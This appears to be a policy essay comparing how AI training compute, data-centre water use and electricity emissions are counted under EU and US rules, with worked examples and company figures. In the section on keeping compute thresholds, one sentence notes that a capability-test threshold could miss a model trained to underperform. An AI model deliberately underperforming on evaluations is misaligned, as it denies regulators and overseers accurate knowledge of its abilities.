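The guidelines exclude experiments whose results reach the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". But if a developer abandons a run and uses its parameters to start the next one, the abandoned run counts. Experiments rarely belong to one model, which is a fair reason to exclude them. However, a developer that experiments more can train an equally capable model with a smaller final run, and only that run would count towards the threshold.

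Counting only the final training run can leave out most of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. For the Chinese companies, they took total spending from stock-market filings, estimated how many operations the published models took, and converted these to dollars using assumed chip prices and utilisation. The estimates are very uncertain. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2 percent, with a plausible range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The percentages also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so experiments' share of operations is probably somewhat smaller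 than their share of spending.

OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. GPT-5's total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's. A rule that counts only final runs would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

#### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

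A developer has to decide whether to include the computation that produces training material as well as the computation that learns from it. For AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, counting only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. Searching for each good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from the move took about 10^11, according to Erben and colleagues. Erben and colleagues would include both, because the system generated the moves from its own current state, and the moves would have been of little use for training another model.

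In reinforcement learning, language models write trial answers and then learn from some or all of them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so writing accounts for a quarter of the total if the model learns from every answer. If it learns from only one answer in ten, writing takes 20 operations for every six used in learning, or 77 percent of the total.

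The guidelines also require developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave synthetic data out unless it is specific to the model in training, partly because developers cannot easily reconstruct how many samples someone else rejected. The Commission's position fits the Act better, since recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as part of the total, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. But because public data is exempt, a developer close to the threshold can publish its synthetic data and, on a plain reading, subtract the compute used to generate it.

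#### Distillation and merging

Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability, but in the EU only the operations that produced the outputs count, and those are few. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Assume, purely for illustration, that each exchange had 2,000 tokens and that Claude used a trillion parameters for each token. Generating them would have taken

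(13 × 10^6) × 2,000 × 2 × 10^12 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about half a percent of the EU threshold. MiniMax could not have calculated even this with any confidence, because outsiders don't know the size of Claude.

Counting the large model's own training would go too far, since every small model distilled from it would cross the threshold, however limited its abilities. New York's original clause was better because it treated distillation as a separate trigger with its own minimum cost. Neither California nor the EU has an equivalent.

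Developers can also merge several trained models by averaging their parameters. Suppose three specialised models share a base that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each took another 10^24. Counting the base once gives a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the merged model, while counting it three times gives 21 × 10^24. The guidelines require providers to include the compute behind the combined weights but don't address a shared base. Counting it once is the sensible reading, because the developer performed those operations only once.

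Erben and colleagues make an exception for models that developers combine into a mixture of experts. They would count only the compute of the largest model, because the combination might be little more capable than its parts. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's rule of adding up all the compute is safer, and a provider with a weak merged model can still argue that the presumption is wrong.

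#### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips run faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, and each halving of precision roughly doubles their speed. The Commission treats all operations alike whatever their precision. For a developer using the hardware formula, the main risk is entering the wrong peak speed. Denain and Wu use 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit work on Nvidia's H800 chip and 1,513 trillion for 8-bit work. Entering the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would lower the compute estimate by about a third.

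Counting operations equally regardless of precision becomes harder to defend for extreme designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with low-energy one-bit operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for such a model, but they derive this from a 38-fold saving in energy, not from a reduction in operations. A training run of 2 × 10^25 operations would then count as about 5 × 10^23, far below the threshold, because it used little electricity. A rule about capability would therefore depend on energy use, but energy data cannot show how much a one-bit operation adds to a model's capability compared with a 16-bit one.

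#### Compute spent at inference

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. Ansari found that no existing threshold includes this computation, and suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

Erben and colleagues leave inference out because users and other companies decide how much of it to do after a model's release. The amount varies with use, so a model has no single figure for inference compute. To limit inference, a regulator would have to monitor cloud companies and their customers, which raises privacy problems that a threshold on training compute does not.

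### One model on both sides of the line

A hypothetical developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, one trillion of them synthetic. To get the synthetic tokens, the developer had a private model of the same size generate ten trillion tokens and discarded nine trillion. In reinforcement learning, the new model then generates another trillion tokens and learns from all of them.

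| Computation | Amount (10^24 FLOP) | Running total (10^24 FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.8 | 7.8 | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 8.6 | No |
| Writing the synthetic data it kept | 0.2 | 8.8 | No |
| Writing the synthetic data it rejected | 1.8 | 10.6 | Yes |
| Experiments, if nine times all of the above | 95.4 | 106 | Yes, and above 10^26 |

Under the Commission's guidelines the total is 10.6 × 10^24, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Without the rejected data, the total would be below the 10^25 threshold. If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would fall to 8.6 × 10^24. If it mistakenly reported 9 × 10^24, the error would be within the permitted 30 percent. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, which could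 include the rejected data, at 17 percent.

The last row uses roughly OpenAI's ratio of experiments to final runs, and its total would also put the model over the thresholds in California and New York. Few people would want to include all of this compute, but the tenfold range is a reason to doubt any comparison between developers' totals unless both used the same boundary.

### Should laws keep compute thresholds?

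The main argument for keeping compute thresholds is that they can be applied earlier than any alternative. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model, and that compute tracks the cost of training, so a threshold spares small developers. They cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. A threshold in dollars would need frequent changes because computing gets cheaper, and it would raise questions about which costs to include. A threshold based on test scores would miss a model that its developer had trained to underperform.

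Critics first object that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading models doubles about every six months, while the EU threshold has stayed the same. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to cross it in April. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, so that regulators can concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which would be a reason to lower it. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to monitor the most advanced models, but not if it is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

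A second objection is that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures without independent technical checks. Distillation, long reinforcement learning and heavy use of inference have also made the size of a training run a less reliable guide to what the finished system can do.

These are good reasons not to let a threshold decide everything, and its defenders mostly agree. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends using it as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The EU's version comes close to this, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model that proves dangerous. The objections apply more strongly to the state laws, which have no comparable way to cover a dangerous model below 10^26 operations. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025),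 the California Legislature accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that it might then need to pass another law.

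## Should water be counted when it is withdrawn or when it is consumed?

A compute threshold applies in the same way wherever a developer trains a model, but the harm from using water depends on the location. Taking a litre from a dry valley does harm that taking a litre from a large river in a wet region does not. A regulator also has to choose whether to count withdrawal, which is all the water a data centre takes from a source, or consumption, which is the part it doesn't return, mostly because that part evaporates. The choice changes the figure for an ordinary cooling tower by about a third and one estimate of data centres' worldwide water use by a factor of sixteen.

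### Inside a cooling tower

Many large data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water. Pipes carry warm water from the building to a tower, where it trickles down through a stream of air. A little of it evaporates, cooling the rest, which flows back to the building. Each litre that evaporates removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that runs its towers all year evaporates roughly 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour of IT energy.

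Evaporation leaves minerals behind. Before they can form scale in the pipes, the operator has to drain some of the water and replace it from the supply. Engineers describe how far they let this go by the "cycles of concentration", the number of times saltier the tower water is than the supply. With W for the water taken in, E for evaporation, B for the drained water and C for the cycles, a tower in steady operation obeys two balances:

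W = E + B (water in equals water out)

W = B × C (minerals in equal minerals out)

The second gives B = W ÷ C, and putting that into the first gives

W = E × C ÷ (C − 1).

An earlier example gave the invented data centre only 21 million litres of water a year, which would suit a site cooled mostly by outside air. Suppose instead that it runs cooling towers all year, evaporates 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy and lets the water reach four cycles of concentration. Over 100 GWh it consumes 150 million litres. It withdraws 150 × 4 ÷ 3 = 200 million litres and drains the other 50 million.

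If the operator treats the water to reach eight cycles, withdrawal falls to 171 million litres but consumption stays at 150 million. The operator would benefit from this change only under a rule that counts withdrawals. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google consumes 80 percent of the water it withdraws, which would correspond to five cycles if all of that water went through cooling towers.

### Water at the power station

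Generating the electricity a site buys also uses water, because coal, gas and nuclear plants have to cool their steam. *Water & Data Centers*, a paper from the Water Foundation, a US philanthropy, cites an estimate that generating power for American data centres consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023, or about 800 billion litres. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (Farid, Towkee and Nasreen, 2026) puts those data centres' electricity use that year at 176 terawatt-hours, which works out to about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, power stations would consume 540 million litres to supply the invented data centre, which draws 120 GWh including its overhead. Its total would be 690 million litres, 22 percent of it on site.

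Another widely cited estimate is far lower. Privette's *AI and Water* reports International Energy Agency figures that data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year worldwide, with about two-thirds going to power supply, a quarter to cooling and 8 percent to making chips. The American estimate for power supply alone is larger than this worldwide total. Farid and colleagues put the electricity use of the world's data centres at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, so the agency's figures imply roughly 0.9 litres per kilowatt-hour for power supply, a fifth of the American rate. At 0.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, power stations would consume 108 million litres for the invented site, which is less than its own towers evaporate. The analyst's choice of average therefore determines whether most of the site's water use happens on site or at the power station.

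Hydropower is the most likely cause of the gap. A coal or nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity must shed two kilowatt-hours of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it sells, which evaporates at most about 3 litres of water. Gas plants need less, and wind and solar need almost none. A national average of 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour is too high for cooling alone, so it almost certainly includes water that evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams.

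Analysts disagree about whether to count water that evaporates from hydropower reservoirs. Those who include it argue that the lake exists because of the dam and that the water it loses never reaches users downstream. Those who leave it out argue that many reservoirs also store drinking and irrigation water and control floods, so electricity should account for only a share of the loss. They add that the river and the land now under the lake were already losing water to the air before the dam existed. The dispute is over how much of the evaporation to assign to electricity, and the answer changes the figures considerably. If a grid gets a tenth of its power from dams that lose 20 litres per kilowatt-hour and the rest from plants that consume 2, its average is 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour with reservoir evaporation and 1.8 without it.

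For a decision about a data centre, the better default is to leave out evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, because a new electricity customer doesn't make the reservoirs any larger. Analysts who want to include it can list it separately so readers can see its share of the total.

### Pipes, rivers and drains

For the invented site, officials could ask for any of five figures.

| Figure | Invented data centre | Who needs it |
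|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal on the peak day | 548,000 litres | The utility that sizes pipes and treatment works |
| Withdrawal over the year | 200 million litres | The office that issues the permit |
| Consumption on site | 150 million litres | The authority for the river basin |
| Discharge | 50 million litres, four times as salty as the supply | The water-quality regulator |
| Consumption at power stations | 108 to 540 million litres | National planners, and authorities in the basins where the power stations are |

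Privette makes the same distinction between the first rows and the third. Withdrawals determine how large the infrastructure and the permit must be, while consumption determines how much water is left for other users and for ecosystems in a drought.

The peak day needs its own row because an annual total can hide it. If the operator switched to cooling with outside air and ran the towers only on the 36 hottest days, annual withdrawal would fall from 200 million litres to just under 20 million. A planner who divided that by 365 would expect 54,000 litres a day. But the site would still need 548,000 litres on each of those 36 days, when gardens and farms also need the most water, so the town would have to build a pipe of the same size. The town also has to decide early, because utilities project demand 20 to 30 years ahead and build infrastructure meant to last 30 to 50, while operators may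 plan a large new data centre only 5 to 10 years ahead, according to Privette. The Water Foundation wants companies to report projected and actual peak demand as well as annual volumes.

The boundary for measuring consumption is the watershed. Privette counts water as consumed if it evaporates, becomes part of a product or flows into another watershed. If the invented site drains its 50 million litres into a sewer that empties into another watershed, its own watershed loses 200 million litres, but a meter at the edge of the site would still record 150 million as consumed.

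Officials who protect streams need to know the volume, temperature and chemistry of discharged water, because neither withdrawal nor consumption measures its effects. The Water Foundation warns that discharge can carry heat and contaminants into local streams. Water drained from a cooling tower is also saltier than the supply by design. Raising the cycles of concentration from four to eight would cut the hypothetical site's discharge from 50 to 21 million litres but double its saltiness.

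Withdrawal is the easiest figure to check. Municipal systems supply 97 percent of data centres' water in the United States, according to the Water Foundation, so the utility already has the reading. Measuring consumption also requires a meter at the drain, and an operator who overstated the discharge would appear to consume less. In a 2021 survey that Privette cites, only 51 percent of operators tracked their water use at all, and 10 percent did so at every site. A rule that required operators to meter both intake and discharge would let officials calculate consumption by subtraction and check both readings against the utility's bills.

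Power-station withdrawals are the only figure that regulators can safely leave out of a data centre's account. Some older plants pass river water through once and return nearly all of it, slightly warmer. Most of the water withdrawn for the world's data centres therefore flows back into rivers, and the International Energy Agency's estimate of those withdrawals, more than 9 trillion litres a year in Privette's summary, is about sixteen times its estimate of their consumption.

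### One site, several WUEs

Definitions of WUE differ on which water to divide by IT energy. ISO and Google subtract the water that leaves the site, while the European Commission's March 2026 draft counts all the fresh water that enters.

Suppose the invented site gets 150 of its 200 million litres from a wastewater treatment plant, 30 million from a river and 20 million from the drinking supply. The same building would get very different grades under the EU's class limits.

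| Water counted | WUE (litres per kilowatt-hour) | Class on the EU scale |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water entering (2024 EU rules) | 0.2 | B |
| Fresh water entering (March 2026 draft) | 0.5 | D |
| All water entering, less water leaving (ISO, Google) | 1.5 | G |
| All water entering | 2.0 | G |
| All water consumed, on site and at power stations | 2.6 to 6.9 | G |

In its summary of the July draft, Linklaters gives the numerator as total water input, but also reports that the formula had not changed since March and that fresh water had replaced drinking water in the definitions. The more natural reading is that the March formula still applies. An operator would still want to check the adopted annexes before paying for a pipe to the treatment plant, because the choice of formula makes the difference between a D and a G rating.

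A good reason to leave reclaimed water out is that doing so gives operators an incentive to stop competing with households for drinking water. Privette reports that the largest operators are already moving to treated wastewater. But treated wastewater is often needed downstream. In a dry valley it may be most of the river's flow in August, and if the data centre evaporates it, people downstream lose it. A site that used only reclaimed water would have a WUE of zero and an A on the March formula while consuming 150 million litres a year.

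Counting intake, by contrast, overstates water use at a site that returns the water it takes. If the operator pumped river water through a heat exchanger and returned all of it ten degrees warmer, removing the heat from 120 GWh would take about 10 billion litres a year. The site would consume almost no water, yet on a plain reading of the draft its WUE would be about 100, a hundred times the limit for the worst class. The draft does exclude water that recirculates within a closed or partly closed cooling system, so operators don't count the same litre more than once.

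The draft also applies a member state's own legal definition of fresh water where one exists. Germany's eco rightly objects that differing national interpretations would make the reported figures hard to compare, because slightly salty groundwater could count as fresh water in one member state but not in another.

The more serious gap is that the March draft requires operators to report total water input and freshwater input, but not what leaves the site. As a result, nobody could work out consumption from the EU database, not even member states, which can see every figure for data centres on their territory under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). Adding a discharge reading would close the gap and require one more meter.

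### Google's 0.26 millilitres

Google's paper on the Gemini assistant gives water as well as energy. The median text prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops. Elsworth and colleagues got the figure by taking the energy per prompt without the building's overhead and multiplying it by the company's average WUE:

(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour ≈ 0.25 millilitres,

which matches the published number apart from rounding. They also calculated a figure for the narrower boundary that counts only the chips in the most efficient data centres. It appears as 0.12 millilitres in the paper's table and 0.15 in its text. Multiplying 0.10 Wh by 1.15 gives 0.115, so the table is right.

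The 0.26 figure covers only the fresh water that Google's own data centres consume. Counting withdrawals would raise it to about 0.33 millilitres. Adding power-station water at the two rates above would bring it to between 0.48 and 1.34 millilitres, though the grids Google uses may differ from either average. The figure also leaves out training and chip factories. Because it is an annual average for the whole fleet, it can't show how much water a prompt takes from a particular river in a particular month. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* notes that reported water metrics typically exclude both electricity generation and chip making.

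Elsworth and colleagues at Google describe their result as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 millilitres. The 45 is Mistral's figure for a 400-token answer. The 50 is the top of a range from Li, Yang and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre for every 10 to 50 answers. In Privette's breakdown, 65 of those 500 millilitres are consumed on site and 435 in generating electricity. Counting only on-site water, as Google does, lowers the GPT-3 estimate to 1.3 to 6.5 millilitres per answer. That is 5 to 25 times Google's figure, compared with 38 to 190 times for the full estimate. Much of the remaining gap may be real progress, because GPT-3 is an old model.

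The same research shows how easily a writer can mix boundaries by accident. Privette reports that training GPT-3 took about 700,000 litres of water on site and 4.7 million litres at power stations. Farid and colleagues quote the 700,000 litres, which leaves out power stations, next to the half-litre for 10 to 50 answers, which includes them. Dividing the first figure by the second would suggest that training used as much water as 14 to 70 million answers. Including power stations in both raises this to 108 to 540 million.

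Sam Altman of OpenAI published a water figure of about 0.3 millilitres per average ChatGPT query along with his energy figure, again without stating a boundary. The water figure is probably on-site consumption, like Google's. Dividing it by the energy figure gives a little under one litre per kilowatt-hour, which is about what a data centre's own cooling would use. At the American average, power-station water alone would have added 1.5 millilitres per query.

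### Weighting litres by scarcity

Adding up litres from different places treats a wet basin and a dry one as equal. ISO 14046, the international standard for water footprints, requires studies to assess the effects of water use, not only its volume. The most common method for this in life-cycle assessment is AWARE (Available Water Remaining). For each river basin, it subtracts the water that people use and the river's ecosystems need from the water available, then divides the remainder by the basin's area. The weight for a litre is the world average of this figure divided by the basin's own, on a scale from 0.1 to 100. A basin with a twentieth of the average gets a weight of 20. The analyst then multiplies the water consumed in each basin by its weight.

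Suppose the invented data centre's valley has a weight of 20, and its power stations are in a wet region with a weight of 0.5. The 150 million litres on site then become 3,000 million litres of world-average water, while the power stations' 540 million litres, the higher estimate, become 270 million. The towers account for 22 percent of the volume but 92 percent of the weighted footprint, so the argument about reservoirs hardly affects the result.

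Real data show a smaller shift in the same direction. In a study summarised by Farid and colleagues, American data centres' water use in 2018 was up to 513 million cubic metres by volume, about three quarters of it for electricity. Weighted by scarcity, the total more than doubled to 1.29 billion cubic metres, and the on-site share rose from about a quarter to more than 40 percent. The West and Southwest had about a fifth of the servers but about 70 percent of the weighted footprint.

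The choice of weights can also create large differences between sites. Farid and colleagues replayed stored runs of small language models on simulated data centres in different places, and found that stress-adjusted water per request varied 11.8-fold. Their model uses the same 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour everywhere, so the physical water barely changes between sites. Almost all the variation comes from the weight, which they set at 1 + 2 × the local water-stress score and which can reach 11. If they had multiplied the score by one instead of two, the maximum weight would have been 6. AWARE's largest weight is a thousand times its smallest, so using it could have produced a much wider range from the same runs.

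A regulator should publish scarcity-weighted figures alongside actual litres, because a utility needs the actual volumes to size its pipes. The regulator should also choose the weighting index itself, since a firm free to choose would pick the one that gives its locations the lowest figures.

In its *Comments on the Draft EU Data Centre Sustainability Rating Scheme* (2026), the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry group, argues that the EU's water classes are too narrow and that a site in a water-rich region may cool with water without harming anyone. The pact's signatories hold 85 percent of the European market by its own count and would benefit from looser classes, but the point about water-rich regions is fair. The pact asks for class limits adjusted to cooling degree days, which would give the most lenient water limits to the hottest places, and in Europe those are often also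 the driest. Adjusting the limits for water stress would fit its argument much better.

### Is AI's water use overstated?

Strong national and global comparisons support the view that data centres use little water. Estimates collected by Privette put agriculture's consumption worldwide at 2,500 to 3,100 trillion litres a year. Data centres, including their electricity, consume 560 billion, or about 0.02 percent of that. In the contiguous United States, data centres take roughly 0.3 percent of the public water supply. American pipes leak 9.3 trillion litres of treated water a year, eighteen times what the country's data centres consumed in 2018.

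Some popular comparisons favour AI because they count water differently on each side. Privette cites 15,000 litres for a kilogram of beef, enough for about 58 million Gemini prompts at Google's figure per prompt. But most of the beef water is rain that falls on pasture and feed crops, while Google's figure covers fresh water that its data centres evaporate. The comparison with leaks also mixes two measures, because utilities withdrew the leaked water and some of it seeps back into the ground, while the data centre figure is for water consumed.

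The best evidence for counting withdrawals is local. In 2021 a Google data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, withdrew 355 million gallons (about 1.3 billion litres), or 29 percent of the city's water demand. Google committed $28.5 million to upgrade the town's water system. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new data-centre construction in the United States since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress, and households may end up paying for the new pipes. The foundation puts the direct consumption of American data centres at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year now and 60 to 110 billion by 2030. It writes for water campaigners and supports communities that want to block projects, so the upper end of that forecast deserves some caution.

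Claims that a chatbot uses a bottle of water per conversation are out of date for a typical text prompt, and the industry uses a small share of national water supply. But the water authority in the dry valley has to decide on 200 million litres from one source, and it can't learn anything about that source from water use per prompt or the industry's national share.

Companies can also make local use look small by reporting "net" consumption, which subtracts water they restore elsewhere. Google, for example, aims to replenish 120 percent of the water it uses. Replenishment projects may be beneficial, but restoring a wetland in one basin does not return water to another. A rule should count gross litres at the site and let firms report replenishment separately, by basin.

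### Saving water by using electricity

Cooling with dry air avoids evaporating water but usually takes more electricity. Peters reports an objection to the EU water grade based on this trade-off. Suppose dry cooling removes all 150 million litres of the invented site's evaporation and adds 12 GWh to its electricity use. Its PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.32, so its energy grade falls from B to C, while its water grade improves from G to A if all its water was fresh.

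Generating the extra electricity for dry cooling consumes between 11 and 54 million litres of water at the power stations. Total consumption still falls by at least 96 million litres. At the higher rate of water use per unit of electricity, dry cooling would have to add more than 33 GWh before it increased total consumption. For any ordinary increase in electricity, dry cooling therefore saves water overall and does not merely move its use to the power station.

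The objection about carbon is stronger. At 345 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids Google used in 2024, generating 12 GWh emits about 4,100 tonnes a year, or 30 to 43 kg for each cubic metre of water saved. In a valley where towns already ration water, many officials would accept those emissions. Google has made a similar choice, and says new data centres in places with high water stress will use air cooling in normal operation.

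Next to a large river in a wet country, the same 4,100 tonnes would save water that is not scarce. But the proposed EU cap of 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour does not vary by location. If the cap counts fresh water, the invented site could run its cooling towers on fresh water for only 73 days a year in either place.

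## Whose electricity is it: the local grid's or the one in the contract?

The estimate that dry cooling would add 4,100 tonnes of emissions a year uses the average emissions of the grids that supply the electricity. An operator could buy certificates for 12 GWh of wind power and report none of those tonnes without changing anything at the site. Both figures follow the GHG Protocol's rules for scope 2, the emissions from bought energy. Since 2015, those rules have required one figure based on the grid and one based on contracts.

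The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions of the grids where it operates. The market-based method assigns emissions according to the company's own purchases, as GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. A company that has contracts or certificates must report under both methods, but may choose which result to use as its headline figure.

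### How certificates work

Electricity from all the generators on a grid mixes, so nobody can trace a unit from a wind farm to a server. Energy certificates, called guarantees of origin in Europe, therefore record who can claim the electricity separately from the power itself. A registry issues one certificate for each megawatt-hour a renewable plant generates, and the plant's owner can sell it with or without the electricity. A buyer who wants to claim the electricity retires the certificate so that nobody else can use it.

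A data centre can get certificates through a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract with a particular plant, or buy them "unbundled" from a plant with which it has no other dealings. Power producers defend separating certificates from physical supply. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, describes guarantees of origin in *Delegated Regulation on a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) as a voluntary instrument for tracking clean electricity independently of real-time physical flows.

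The accounts add up only if everyone else stops counting the clean power that a buyer has claimed. Suppose an invented grid generates 1,200 GWh a year, 300 from wind and sun with no emissions and 900 from coal and gas at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. It emits 360,000 tonnes, an average of 300 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the invented data centre buys certificates for its 120 GWh and reports zero, the other customers' 1,080 GWh should carry all 360,000 tonnes, or 333 grams per kilowatt-hour. Accountants call this average the residual mix. If the other customers keep using the 300-gram average, they report 324,000 tonnes, and 36,000 tonnes appear in nobody's accounts. The 2015 rules let companies use the grid average where no residual mix is available.

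### Four figures for one building

On this grid, the invented data centre could report any of the following.

| Method | Calculation | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 120 GWh × 300 g | 36,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, annual certificates for all electricity | 120 GWh × 0 g | 0 tonnes |
| Market-based, hourly matching, half the electricity matched | 60 GWh × 400 g | 24,000 tonnes |
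| Market-based, hourly matching, solar certificates only | 80 GWh × 400 g | 32,000 tonnes |

Under hourly matching, a certificate covers only electricity used in the hour when the plant generated it. The operator counts the rest at the average emissions rate of the grid's fossil plants, 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The residual mix would have the same rate once buyers had claimed all the clean power.

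The last row assumes that all the certificates come from a solar farm that runs steadily for eight hours a day. To generate the 120 GWh that the data centre uses in a year, the farm needs an output of 41 megawatts, three times the data centre's average draw of 13.7. But only 40 GWh of the data centre's use falls in the hours when the farm is running. The operator would need wind power or batteries to match more of its use.

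Hourly matching can give a higher figure than the location-based method. A company on this grid that matched less than a quarter of its electricity would report more than the location-based 36,000 tonnes, because it could no longer count its share of the clean power that other customers had claimed.

Annual certificates can also be cheap. At an illustrative price of €1 per megawatt-hour, the operator could remove all 36,000 tonnes from its market-based figure for €120,000, or about €3.30 a tonne.

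### What the large AI companies report

Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* put its scope 2 emissions in fiscal 2024 at about 10 million tonnes by the location-based method and about 0.26 million by the market-based method. Since fiscal 2020, the location-based figure had more than doubled, while the market-based figure had fallen by about two fifths. Someone who saw only the market-based figures would think the climate impact of Microsoft's electricity was shrinking.

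Google's *2025 Environmental Report* gives its 2024 electricity emissions as about 11 million tonnes by the location-based method and 3.1 million by the market-based method. Google says it has bought enough renewable energy to match its electricity use every year since 2017. The market-based figure is still above zero because certificates must come from the same market as the consumption, and Google bought more than it needed in some regions and less in others, notably in Asia. Google also publishes an hourly figure, under which carbon-free sources supplied 66 percent of its electricity in 2024. That share includes clean power already on the local grid, so it is higher than it would be if only Google's own contracts were matched hour by hour.

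Itdaily's *EU weakens climate rules for data centers* reports that Google's electricity use rose by 37 percent in 2025, its sharpest increase in a calendar year, and that the company held down its reported operational emissions by buying more clean energy. If its grids' average emissions per unit of electricity stayed the same, its location-based emissions would also have risen by 37 percent, to about 15 million tonnes. The article also reports that Amazon's emissions from purchased energy rose by 34 percent, without specifying whether the figure is location-based or market-based. A location-based rise of that size would mostly reflect higher electricity use, but a market-based one could also mean that Amazon's clean-energy purchases had not kept up with its electricity use.

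The choice of method also changes the carbon figure for a single answer. Elsworth and colleagues at Google put the median Gemini text prompt at 0.03 grams of CO2e. They used a market-based factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour and added about 0.01 grams for hardware manufacture and other sources. With the location-based factor of 345 grams, the calculation changes as follows:

market-based: 0.24 Wh × 94 g per kilowatt-hour + 0.01 g ≈ 0.03 g

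location-based: 0.24 Wh × 345 g per kilowatt-hour + 0.01 g ≈ 0.09 g.

The location-based figure is nearly three times as high for the same prompt on the same machines. It is still tiny, but the difference could reverse a ranking. If a competitor also used 0.24 Wh per prompt, bought no certificates and ran on a grid that emits 150 grams per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cause 0.036 grams per prompt. Google's electricity causes 0.083 grams under the location-based method and 0.023 under the market-based method, so the competitor would look better under the first and worse under the second.

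The accounting method also affects trends. Google reported that the median prompt's carbon footprint fell by a factor of 44 in the year to May 2025, while its energy use fell by a factor of 33. The extra drop in carbon came from a lower market-based emissions factor, so it reflects Google's electricity contracts rather than how efficiently its machines answer prompts.

### How certificates changed progress towards climate targets

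Many companies measure progress towards climate targets with the market-based figure. In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), Anders Bjørn, Shannon Lloyd and colleagues tested how this affects measured progress at 115 companies. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether corporate targets fit the Paris climate agreement, had approved the companies' targets.

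The companies reported that their combined scope 2 emissions fell by about 31 percent between 2015 and 2019. When Bjørn and colleagues removed the reductions claimed through certificates, the fall was about 10 percent. SBTi's path for limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires a cut of 4.2 percent of starting emissions a year, or about 17 percent over four years. Its path for staying well below 2 °C requires 2.5 percent a year, or 10 percent over four years. The companies therefore appeared far ahead of the stricter path, but without certificates they missed it and only just met the looser one. The researchers estimated that if companies kept using certificates at the same rate, 42 percent of the scope 2 cuts they had promised would not happen in the real world.

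That last estimate depends on earlier research, discussed in the next section, which found that buying certificates on their own rarely leads to new renewable plants. The gap between 31 and 10 percent doesn't depend on that research. Anyone comparing two firms' progress, or one firm's progress with a legal limit, would have to know how much of that progress came from certificates.

The Science Based Targets initiative considered making it harder for companies to count clean-energy investments against fossil fuel emissions, but dropped the rule after lobbying by technology industry groups, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *Tech companies lobbied away stricter rules on gas-powered data centers*. Engadget's example is the gas turbines that companies are installing where the local grid can't supply a new data centre. If the data centre's owner runs the turbines,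 their emissions are scope 1 and clean-energy certificates can't reduce them. If a separate power company owns the turbines and sells the electricity to the data centre, the emissions are scope 2 for the data centre, the only scope in which certificates count.

### The proposal to match certificates by the hour

Under GHG Protocol's 2015 scope 2 rules, companies should use certificates generated in the same market as their electricity consumption and "as close as possible" to it in time. In practice, according to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, companies have used certificates from any time in the same year and from anywhere in markets as large as the EU or the United States and Canada together. GHG Protocol began revising the rules in 2022, and a working group of about 45 experts spent two years on proposals.

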